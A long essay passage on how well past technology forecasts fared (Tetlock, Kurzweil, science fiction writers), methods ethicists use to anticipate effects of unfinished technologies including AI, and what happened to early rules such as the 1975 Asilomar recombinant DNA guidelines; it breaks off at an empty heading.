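Knowing the base rate, meaning how often things of that kind happen, would have improved a forecaster's score only slightly. If a forecaster in 1967 had somehow known that about 45 percent of such innovations arrive on time, and had said 45 percent every time, the score would have been 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Forecasters gain more by telling the likely innovations from the unlikely ones. Suppose that 20 of the 100 were about computing and that 16 of those came true, along with 29 of the other 80. Saying 80 percent for computing and 36 percent for the rest would have scored about 0.22.

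Nobody in 1967 had a base rate for lists of innovations, and the success rate of pure guessing is hard to define even now. For example, there is no obvious probability that a random guess would name the decade in which people learn to hibernate. New Space Economy reports that six of the eight forecasting methods in the extended project did better than a theoretical random guess. Muehlhauser did not find the model of guessing in Fye's study convincing. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which scores the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions, has the same difficulty. It argues that getting even 30 percent right is much better than chance because the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions. This is probably true of bold predictions, but showing it would require estimating the chance of guessing each one correctly.

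### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. For the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked 284 experts for probabilities on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget over the next ten years. Random guessing would get one in three of these right. On average the experts did only slightly better than chance, and those who explained events with one big idea did worst. Specialists in a country did little better than well-informed people from other fields.

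Most of the "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 book looked only three to five years ahead, because hardly any of the ten-year questions had come due. People often cite his later statement that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless, but Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found the drop smaller than he had assumed.

In Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, most questions closed within six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at putting the right answer above 50 percent. The best performers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did substantially better that far ahead, and about as well as they did four months ahead. This suggests that skilled people's accuracy may fall slowly, but results from forecasts up to a year ahead can't show how accurate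 they would be twenty years ahead.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the forecasters a fair chance, they had picked two things that rarely change, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

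The result on nuclear weapons is some of the best evidence that specialist knowledge can help over decades, and it is the closest Tetlock's work comes to a technology forecast. Specialist knowledge may have helped more with nuclear weapons than with borders because preparations for a bomb can be followed. A country that wants one needs reactors or enrichment plants, trained people and many years, whereas borders can move after a coup or a collapse that nobody saw coming. If this explanation is right, specialists should do well on technologies that need large and visible preparations, and worse on anything a small group can build quickly. But it is a guess based on two subjects, and the study did not test it.

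Tetlock's lessons about method apply to technology better than his five-year limit does. Forecasters can write a precise question and put a probability on it in the same way for a battery as for an election. The limit applies less well because, as Luu points out, many technology forecasts are about whether an existing trend will continue, which seems easier to predict than a revolution. In 1980, for example, it was reasonable to expect computers to keep getting smaller and faster, while the Arab Spring began with a chain of accidents that nobody could have predicted.

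### Is the record fine or bad?

Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had asked him how well past thinkers had predicted the future. He commissioned Arb's study to find out, and he called their record "fine". He thought Asimov's half-right record was impressive because the predictions were detailed and not obvious. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Karnofsky called Heinlein's record really bad and Clarke's somewhere in between.

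Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached the opposite conclusion. He couldn't score most of them, because their predictions were too vague or were about dates still to come. Of those he could score, Kurzweil got 7 percent right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. A business partner of Kurzweil's had cited the same list of his predictions as evidence that 86 percent were right.

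Part of this gap comes from how strictly predictions were graded. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this as wrong because only the book-sized ones were in use. He accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. For example, volunteers had scored 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and Karnofsky grouped "weakly true" verdicts with "true" ones. Even so, Karnofsky found that false or weakly false verdicts outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu averaged the volunteers' marks for each prediction and found that only three of the 105 rounded to "true".

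Luu similarly objects that Karnofsky's percentages for the science fiction writers leave out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses. Counting all of these as wrong lowers Asimov from 44 to 35 percent, Clarke from 47 to 40 and Heinlein from 32 to 28. This is harsher than Luu's own rule, which would exclude the ambiguous predictions and count the near misses as wrong, but Asimov's and Clarke's records still look respectable. His more serious objection is that some of the predictions Arb marked as clearly right were hardly predictions. One was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and in others the writer said only that something "may well" happen.

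How strictly to score a forecast depends on what it is for. Someone who had bet on Kurzweil's list would have lost, and Luu's scoring reflects that. A committee drafting privacy rules for computers that people carry all day could have used the prediction about rings, pins and cards even though the details were wrong. But a reader who scores loosely after the event can find a success almost anywhere. Luu mentions people who credit the architect Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he once spoke of an accounting system for wealth related to energy. A committee would need to say beforehand which part of a forecast its rule depends on, and score only that part strictly.

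Neither sample provides much evidence about specialists. Karnofsky chose people famous for their stories, and Luu's futurists were famous for bold claims about subjects that he thinks they mostly did not understand. For contrast, Luu looked at internal memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and that this could threaten the company. Luu attributes their success to deep knowledge of the subject, but he admits that he picked his good predictors from memory, so he already knew they had been right. Good information was also not enough a decade later, when Microsoft's Steve Ballmer said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

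Karnofsky thinks forecasts about AI deserve more trust than Asimov's because people have spent thousands of hours on them and stated their uncertainty in numbers. Luu replies that stating a probability adds nothing when the model behind it depends mostly on one guessed input.

### Trends, dates and social effects

Forecasts do best where a trend is already visible and has a reason to continue. Albright gives this explanation for the 80 percent accuracy of the computing and communication forecasts. The technology had been getting cheaper and more capable for years before 1967, and lower costs let more people experiment with it, which led to further improvements. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they could not explain why.

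Forecasters can extend a trend more safely when they know what drives it. *Forecasting technological innovation* (2012) tested several rules for predicting how fast technologies improve by applying them to past data. Rules based on the amount produced did better than rules based on time. This would make sense if manufacturers learn by making things. But a forecaster who uses a production-based rule to predict a date must also predict production.

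Kurzweil's forecasts show how a trend can mislead. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, the real annual gain was 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was slowing. Kurzweil also expected computer performance to grow at an ever faster rate. He relied on the shape of the curve and paid too little attention to the engineering reasons for a slowdown, which, as Luu recalls, undergraduate courses were already teaching.

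Forecasters often get the date wrong even when they are right about the technology. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better for predicting when. Their forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Popular writers seem to expect technologies too early. Scientific American, looking back at Asimov's predictions for 2014, concludes that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. A committee that has experts but no long run of data should therefore trust the experts more on whether a technology will work than on when it will arrive.

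There is much less evidence about forecasts of social effects. Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts were mostly about inventions. Kott and Perconti left out their sources' forecasts about how armies would fight, although they found many of these very prescient. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post, says that futurists are often right about what is feasible but show little ability to predict long-term social consequences. The writer formed this impression from reading many old predictions and did not count how many were right.

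Arb's scorers separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for the purely technical ones, so subtracting the technical totals from the overall totals gives a rough count for the rest.

| Writer | What technology could do | Technology with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
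| Asimov | 11 right, 4 wrong (73%) | 12 right, 25 wrong (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 right, 82 wrong (51%) | 44 right, 66 wrong (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 right, 20 wrong (41%) | 5 right, 21 wrong (19%) |

All three writers were less accurate about the economy and culture than about technology. Together they were right in 51 percent of their predictions about technology alone and 35 percent of their other predictions. These figures leave out ambiguous cases, and most of the predictions counted are Clarke's. The social predictions may also have been harder to get right.

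Specialists have done better in one small case. Kott and Perconti describe a study of forecasters who predicted in 1981 that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but could still be luck. The forecasters could also reason from existing hospitals, patients and budgets, while AGI had no equivalents in 2019.

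## How ethicists predict effects from a technology that is not finished

Guidelines depend mostly on impact forecasts, which have the weakest record of any kind of forecast. In response, ethicists of technology have developed methods for working out what an unfinished technology might do to people. Most of these methods date from after 2005, when James Moor argued that ethicists could not wait for a technological revolution to finish before examining it.

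### Moor's three proposals

Moor expected revolutions in genetic technology, neurotechnology and nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, to join the one in computing. He had already seen rules lag behind computers. Computer programs did not fit easily into any existing model of intellectual property, so it was unclear who could own or copy them. Moor called such a gap a policy vacuum. The book version of his essay, *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2009), starts from the belief that people can collectively choose which technologies to have and how to use them.

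He proposed that ethicists assess a technology continuously, before, during and after its development, and that they work closely with social scientists and with the scientists and engineers who build it. He also proposed that their analysis be more detailed than applying a general moral theory would produce, so that it can guide particular decisions.

The first proposal requires less foresight than Simon's argument does, because an ethicist who returns to a technology every year can correct last year's mistakes. David Sanford Horner nevertheless doubted that anyone could fill policy vacuums by anticipating them. His reasons were imperfect information, sudden breaks in a trend and predictions that change what they predict. These are good reasons to distrust a single early forecast, but weaker reasons to distrust one that somebody keeps revising.

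In 2025 the philosopher Philip Brey compared Moor's essay with what had happened since and judged it largely correct. Most research in the ethics of technology now concerns emerging technologies, and ethicists have better methods and work for governments and companies. Genetic technology advanced dramatically, but nanotechnology and neurotechnology changed society less than people had expected. Renewable energy, which Moor did not list, underwent a revolution.

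Ethicists spent some of their first substantial funding on nanotechnology, which has so far turned out less important than they thought. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, paid for research on ethical, legal and social questions, and Europe and Japan started similar programmes. Brey's evidence of progress is mostly about how much work ethicists do and how they do it. He does not show that their predictions came true or reduced harm.

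### Brey's three levels

Brey (2012) proposed one of the new methods in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*. He wrote that ethicists who speculate freely may spend years on problems that never arise, but if they refuse to speculate, they can say nothing until it is late. He described two approaches between these extremes. The more cautious one is to study only the features that nearly every version of a technology will have. For example, people knew early on that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it. Ethicists can also forecast particular devices and uses, which lets them find many more issues but risks being wrong. Brey preferred forecasting to the extent that the forecasts are reliable.

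His method, anticipatory technology ethics, divides the work into three levels. Nuclear technology can illustrate all of them.

- The technology level covers the techniques themselves, in this case splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. Ethicists ask whether the techniques are objectionable in themselves, what nearly every use of them will bring about, and whether they could lead to something terrible. Waste and the possibility of a bomb both belong here.
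- The artifact level covers the things people build with the techniques, such as reactors, bombs and smoke detectors. Ethicists ask the same questions about each type of device.
- The application level covers particular uses of a device. A reactor can raise new issues when a company builds it beside a town and ignores the residents' worries about pollution and noise.

Ethicists use forecasts mainly at the lower two levels. At the technology level, Brey thinks they can learn what they need from engineers. To find out what people will build and how they will use it, ethicists should start with existing forecasts and then question engineers, historians and sociologists of technology, and marketing experts. Science fiction can also supply ideas, provided that somebody checks whether they are plausible. Ethicists may also need to make their own forecasts, because ordinary forecasters seldom ask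 who will be harmed. For example, if a portable device will let doctors run medical tests at the bedside, an ethicist will want to know which patients will get it.

The next step is to identify ethical issues by comparing each description with a list of values. To do this, ethicists turn each value into conditions that somebody can check. Brey defines information privacy as the right to control access to personal information about oneself. For a future brain scanner that makes thought processes visible, an ethicist would ask whether the person being scanned could stop others from seeing the results. If not, the scanner raises a privacy issue. Brey's checklist covers harms, rights, justice and well-being. He admits that any such list is incomplete, since most would omit whether advanced robots should have rights. He therefore also recommends reading the ethical literature and asking the people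 affected.

Ethicists then estimate how serious each issue is and how likely it is to matter in society, and they look for conflicts between values, such as privacy and security. They can use the results to advise designers, decide who is responsible for what, or recommend policy.

The main difficulty is that the most reliable predictions may not be the most useful. Statements about a whole technology need little forecasting, but Brey thinks the fundamental issues with nuclear technology probably matter less than specific issues with weapons and energy. Those specific issues depend on what people choose to build and do, which specialists predict poorly. His ideal forecast would also date future devices and applications, although experts are better at predicting whether a technology will work than when. Brey calls parts of his method sketchy and reports no case where someone applied it and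 later compared the results with events.

### Three earlier methods

Brey built his method partly by criticising three others. One was ethical technology assessment, which Palm and Hansson proposed in 2006. Ethicists would talk to developers throughout a technology's life, compare its expected features with a checklist of nine issues, and report any conflicts while designers could still change the technology. Palm and Hansson did not try to predict far ahead. Brey thought the approach original and workable, but vague about what ethicists should ask developers and how they should analyse the answers. He also found the checklist too short, since it left out autonomy, human dignity and informed consent.

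Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding looked further ahead in 2010 with techno-moral scenarios, which are stories about how a technology and people's moral beliefs might change each other. Scenario writers describe current beliefs and rules, use arguments from past controversies to predict the coming debate, and imagine its most plausible outcome. One scenario followed medical experiments on people in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030. The scenarios are meant to allow for techno-moral change, the subject of Swierstra's *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013).

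Brey credits the scenarios with taking moral change seriously and tracing whole patterns of argument. He objects that they predict what people will argue about, which may differ from what ought to concern them. The public might overlook a serious problem hidden inside a complicated machine, or argue over a danger that does not exist. This is a fair objection for an ethicist to make, but a committee would still want to know which rules people will accept in twenty years. The greater weakness is that a single story covering two decades has many steps, any of which can turn out wrong.

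The ETICA project, a study of emerging information technologies, collected predictions and ethical concerns from government documents, academic articles and companies' visions of the future. Its researchers assumed that combining many sources would make up for the biases of each. They listed the issues in a table, ranked them and made recommendations to policymakers. Brey called this possibly the most elaborate approach of its time, but noted that many of the sources used no proper forecasting method and that much of the analysis covered general features, with few devices considered in detail. Combining sources corrects errors only when the sources make different ones. If a hundred articles about nanotechnology all repeat the same hopeful estimate, counting them will make the estimate look well supported.

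### Testing a future technology on volunteers

All of these methods rely on somebody's judgement about how people will behave. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose to observe behaviour instead. Researchers simulate a technology that does not exist yet, assign volunteers at random to different versions of it, and measure what they do. The simulation can be as simple as a written description, or it can be a fake app, a virtual reality scene or a robot that a hidden person controls. More expensive simulations include purpose-built habitats where volunteers live as if they were on Mars.

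The three researchers had used simple versions of the method on driverless cars. Starting in 2016, they and their colleagues asked people whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash, and one online experiment collected over 40 million decisions. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted a car that put its passengers first. Regulators learned of this conflict before anyone could buy such a car.

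An experiment on lie detection shows what the method can add to a specialist's guess. People rarely accuse each other of lying, partly because they are bad at spotting lies and a false accusation can hurt both sides. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if everyone had a machine that spotted lies better than they could. They had volunteers write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, then trained a language model to tell them apart, which it did correctly 67 percent of the time. Another 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half the statements were lies. A correct judgement earned them 50 pence, and an accusation put the writer's bonus at risk.

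Without the algorithm, 19 percent of the judges made an accusation. In a second group, where every judge saw the algorithm's verdict, 30 percent did. A third group could buy the verdict for 5 pence, and 32 percent of its judges made accusations, although only 31 percent bought it. The buyers trusted the verdict much more, and when the algorithm classified a statement as a lie, 85 percent of them made the accusation, compared with 40 percent of the judges who received the verdict automatically.

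A committee might conclude that lie detectors will lead to more false accusations. Readers can make a rough check using the published percentages, because each group had 510 judges.

| Access to the algorithm | Correct accusations | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone sees the verdict | 94 | 61 |
| Judges can buy the verdict | 83 | 79 |

When everyone saw the machine's verdict, almost all of the extra accusations were correct. False accusations rose noticeably only when people chose whether to consult the machine, and even that increase was small enough that it could be chance. Rules about how people get access to a lie detector might therefore matter more than rules about whether they may have one. Few specialists would have predicted this from the algorithm's accuracy alone.

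The result still comes from strangers who spent about four minutes judging weekend plans for small sums. An employer who used a lie detector on the same staff every week would learn how often it is wrong, and would have to keep working with the people accused of lying. Rahwan and colleagues describe three general threats to such experiments. Volunteers may not behave as real users will. The real technology may differ from the simulated one. Twenty years ago, for example, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve their thinking, but the field developed differently. Society may also change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

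To limit these problems, Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to study technologies that have at least reached a small prototype, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. AGI in 2019 met none of these criteria. They recommend studying narrower uses of AI separately, such as driverless cars or machines that decide which patients to treat first. Some such experiments came early enough to be useful. About a decade before AI agents became common, researchers found that people cooperated less with cooperative machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. A committee in 2019 could have used this result without predicting when such agents would arrive.

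### How an "if" turns into a "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science in Darmstadt, thought that much of this work should never start. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) discusses nanotechnology and proposals to enhance the human body and mind. He noticed that ethicists often began a sentence with a remote possibility and ended it with a demand for immediate action, by which point the reader had forgotten that the possibility was remote.

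Nordmann's clearest example is ageing. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment is like murder. Nordmann accepts this as a legitimate hypothetical question, but some advocates turned it into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. The same reasoning has since appeared in debates about AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

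Extrapolating from a trend can also hide the "if". In 2002 paralysed patients could use brain signals to send 2 bits a minute to a computer, and by about 2006 they could send 40. According to the minutes of a workshop, at this rate they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the patients were learning to control a spelling device by concentrating, and that no existing trend led from there to transmitting thoughts. The bit rate of such a device does not show whether it can read a mind.

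In terms of probability, Nordmann's complaint is that people forget the condition attached to a prediction. For example, someone might quote the town council's 80 percent chance of traffic jams and forget that it assumed cheap cars. The conditional prediction may still be sound.

Careful wording cannot resolve another of his objections, that ethical concern is a scarce resource and people were using it on thought-reading machines while ignoring electrodes that doctors were already putting into patients' brains. These deep-brain stimulators relieved tremors and depression but also affected mood and control over movement. He recommended that ethicists examine the promises scientists make today and the research those promises justify, or wait for a real problem such as the toxicity of nanoparticles. He contrasted speculative ethics with the response to global warming, where people first checked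 that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

Brey's later verdict on nanotechnology gives Nordmann some support. But the futures on his list included increasingly independent machines that criminal law would have to deal with, and by 2025 companies were selling AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. Waiting is also riskier when a technology spreads quickly. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) cites evidence that generative AI has spread through workplaces and institutions faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did. If a harm is serious enough, preparing for it can be worthwhile even when it is unlikely, so an ethicist cannot dismiss a future just because it sounds incredible.

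Ethicists who work on AI have faced similar objections. One is that they spread hype, because warning about extremely powerful systems means agreeing with AI companies that such systems are coming. Another is that they distract from present harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that treating AI's development as unavoidable moves attention toward speculative long-term risks and away from what governments could do now. It also argues that this view leaves decisions to experts at the expense of wider democratic debate.

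A third objection is that such predictions assume technological determinism, the belief that a machine's own properties determine its effects on society. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, found a version of this problem on both sides of the debate over whether AGI will transform society. They concluded that the two sides disagree mostly about how technology has changed history, and much less about the machines. If so, better evidence about what AI can do will not resolve the disagreement by itself.

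### Lazar's reply

Seth Lazar, who coined the term "technological horizon", agrees with critics that determinism has led to bad predictions and that people are poor at forecasting complex social events. He still thinks early ethical work is necessary when a technology is advancing quickly, can reach the public soon after its discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and can still be steered. He believes AI meets all of these conditions, though he notes that how soon it can reach the public is contentious because economies often absorb inventions slowly.

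His solution is to ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if today's AI systems gained some plausible new capability and people used them in today's institutions. This is a smaller question than how the world will go under AI, which he does not try to predict. He answers with a list of separate features that make an outcome more or less likely. None of them makes it certain, so people can still intervene.

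Lazar's main example is the AI agent, a program built on a language model that can carry out a long series of steps without a person checking each one. He first supposes that agents become reliable enough for everyday tasks. He then notes that a few large companies run the platforms where people shop, search and talk, and already have considerable power over those users. If these companies control the agents, he expects power to become more concentrated, because agents greatly extend what their owners can do.

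Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a hotel. If a company that sells advertising to hotels controls the agent, the agent can favour hotels that pay, and the traveller may never see the alternatives. The same agent could compare every hotel and ignore the advertising if the traveller controlled it. The prediction is that the agent's effects depend on who controls it, which people can change. This prediction remains useful whether agents become reliable in one year or ten.

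However, it is hard to say what would prove Lazar's prediction wrong. He predicts only a tendency, so if power did not become more concentrated, he could say that something else had offset it. To make the prediction checkable, he would need to choose a measure, such as the share of online purchases that pass through the three largest companies, and state how much higher it should be where those companies run the agents.

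Lazar's reply to the charge of hype, that conditional predictions cannot plausibly contribute to it, is too strong. Nordmann's examples were all conditional, and readers forgot the condition anyway. An ethicist can reduce the risk by stating the probability of the condition next to the prediction, but newspapers and companies may still leave it out.

He has a better answer to the objection that concern about future harm distracts from present harm. He argues that whether it does is a question of fact that critics cannot settle in advance, and that concern about one problem may even help people notice another. He adds that future harms might be more serious, and that ethicists can only find out by studying them.

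### Is transformative AI inside the horizon?

Agents are a fairly small step from existing systems, but Lazar also considers transformative AI, which would cause rapid, radical change in nearly every part of society and have unprecedented capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He thinks there is a non-trivial chance that somebody will develop it within a decade of his 2025 essay, and he suspects that it lies inside the horizon. He assumes that transformative AI will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and that the rest of the world will look roughly as it does now when it arrives.

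He supports the first assumption by comparing two language models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's much older GPT-2. They have similar architectures, and he expects transformative AI to resemble current systems at least as closely. This similarity would make transformative AI easier to steer, because the same companies would probably build it and today's training and testing methods might still apply.

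But a similar architecture reveals little about capability. Someone who understood GPT-2 thoroughly could not have listed what R1 would be able to do. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as brittle and narrow, and many thought real command of language would require AGI. If specialists misjudged the next few years of a familiar design, they could easily misjudge the next ten. A committee can therefore rely on the first assumption for rules about testing and access, but much less for rules about particular abilities.

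The second assumption is reasonable for the day transformative AI arrives, because laws, companies and families change slowly and a specialist in 2025 knew a great deal about them. It becomes less reasonable soon afterwards, because by definition this technology changes nearly everything quickly. Its later effects would occur in a world that its first effects had already altered, so the horizon could include the first year of the transition but not the tenth. Less powerful AI might also change society before transformative AI exists.

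Lazar acknowledges this difficulty. He says that when a technology affects everything, assuming the rest of the world stays the same becomes the greater risk, and that ethicists should then describe how society would get from one state to the next. Doing so means relying again on the long chains of events that his method was meant to avoid.

He has a more modest suggestion that needs much less forecasting. Ethicists can ask what a company's stated aim leaves out. If a laboratory says it will build a safe superintelligence, they can ask how the public would keep control of it, since a safe machine could still take decisions away from voters. They can also look for assumptions in present laws and moral theories that AI might break. For example, most theories assume that people have roughly equal abilities and cannot copy themselves, but software could copy itself. His suggestion is close to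 Nordmann's advice to examine the promises people make today, although the two philosophers disagree about speculation. This approach can show a committee which rules may stop working, but not what should replace them.

### Successful warnings and false alarms

Lazar's best evidence that early ethics works is the case of biased algorithms. Machine learning systems that help make decisions about people can discriminate against minorities, for instance because they learn from past decisions that were discriminatory. Lazar says the harm has been smaller than a reader of the research might have feared. He credits the researchers, who showed that the bias was predictable, proposed ways to reduce it and campaigned against systems that nobody could fix.

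This may be true, but the essay does not establish it. Lazar neither measures the harm nor estimates what it would have been without the warnings. Companies might have adopted the systems more slowly than expected for other reasons, and existing laws against discrimination might have deterred them. The harm might also be larger than it appears, because people who are refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn why.

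Lazar treats similar evidence differently elsewhere in the same essay. People predicted that the internet would trap everyone in political echo chambers, that targeted advertising would control their behaviour, and that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions. He thinks the outcomes were again milder or more complicated than predicted, but here he concludes that the warnings were wrong. Harm may fail to appear because a warning worked or because it was mistaken, so we need other evidence to know which.

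He could point out that researchers on bias were able to test an algorithm and measure how often it made mistakes about each group, whereas some of the other warnings assumed that a technology would do what it could do. Demonstrating the mechanism makes a warning more credible, but it requires a system that already exists. Lazar says only that the researchers intervened in advance "or at least early". The case therefore supports acting before a technology is entrenched more than Simon's hope of acting before it exists.

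Even a demonstrated mechanism is not enough to show that the response reduced the harm. Someone also has to compare those who acted on the warning with those who did not. In an invented example, researchers warn that lending algorithms will wrongly refuse minority applicants at a rate 6 percentage points higher than the rate for other applicants. Some lenders change their algorithms and others ignore the warning. A few years later, an inspector measures the gap in both groups of lenders.

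| Gap at lenders that acted | Gap at lenders that did not | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 points | The warning was right and the response worked |
| 6 points | 6 points | The warning was right but the response failed |
| 1 point | 1 point | The warning was wrong, or something else reduced the gap everywhere |

The comparison can still mislead. Lenders that act on warnings may have been more careful to begin with, so the inspector would also need to know the gap before anyone made changes. In the last case, all the lenders might have bought their software from a supplier that had quietly fixed it because of the warning. The inspector could check by running the old version on the same applications. If it produced the 6-point gap, the warning was right, and the supplier's records could show whether the researchers' warning led to the fix.

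A fair record would also include harms that nobody warned about. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, point to many documented cases in which AI harmed society in ways its developers neither intended nor expected. Other people may have been able to foresee some of those harms. To find out, researchers would need dated warnings from before each system was released, including warnings about harms that never happened.

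## What happened to guidelines written early for other technologies

A correct warning has led to a rule that nobody followed, and a mistaken one has led to a rule that did some good anyway. Six groups tried to write rules early, though at different stages of a technology's development. Biologists were already splicing genes when they agreed on precautions in 1975, while nobody has yet built the nanomachines or the mirror-image bacteria that other groups wanted to restrict. Only those last two cases fully match Simon's idea of a rule written before the technology exists.

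### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that made the joining much easier, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. In July 1974 the academy's committee, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that researchers universally observed the pause.

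In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a dangerous gene, escape from a laboratory and spread disease or cancer. They had very little data. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, gave this as their reason for caution and added that later research might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less likely than they suspected.

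Some of the specialists lacked the relevant expertise. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had probably had too little. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. But scientists continued to regard the strain as a potential cause of epidemics until 1977.

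The conference's rule matched precautions to estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while at the highest they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. Riskier experiments also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The conference ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as those with toxin genes, or with more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

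A rough calculation shows why weak bacteria were not enough by themselves. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the later US guidelines called for strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so if somebody spilled 10 litres, the number of survivors would be about

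10,000 ml × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁸ = 100,000.

Air locks and limits on volume therefore still mattered, and they mattered more because the weakened strains were hardier than their makers had believed, as Grace notes.

The scientists at Asilomar had no authority over anyone else, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did, because it funded most of the research in the United States and could withhold the money. Its new advisory committee adopted the conference's provisional statement the day after the meeting ended, and the agency issued full guidelines in 1976. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) describes this as the step that turned a few scientists' promise into a rule for the whole field. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies imposed the same rules on the researchers they funded and that most companies followed them voluntarily.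 Congress debated several bills, including one for a total moratorium, and passed none.

Scientists soon concluded that the guidelines were too strict. The NIH revised them in December 1978 and added a procedure for further changes. It would publish each proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, discuss it in public and leave the decision to the director. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the revision also suggested shifting the burden of proof to whoever wanted special precautions. In January 1980 the agency relaxed the rules for K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in about 80 percent of all experiments, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with the strain. In April 1981 its advisory committee also began discussing a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary, from David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell, who had attended. In 1982 the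 committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH money. The guidelines were still in force in August 2026, when the agency published a draft of a broader biosafety policy to replace them (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

It is hard to credit the guidelines with preventing an epidemic. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists had done millions of these experiments in twenty years without any documented harm to public health. The safety record continued after most of the restrictions were lifted, which suggests that there was little danger to begin with, as Grace also concludes. She adds that the caution was not foolish, since a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known that the danger was small.

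The rules did have other benefits. Many newcomers to the field had been sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth with only a cotton plug for protection, and the Asilomar rules made them learn safer habits. Berg and Singer also think the scientists' openness helped avoid restrictive laws. This is plausible, and avoiding such laws mattered because an agency can relax a guideline much faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

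It is less clear whether the precautions would have been enough against a real danger. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of escape. The rules would prevent half the stomach aches if that were all the organism caused, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay it by only about a month.

### What Asilomar left out

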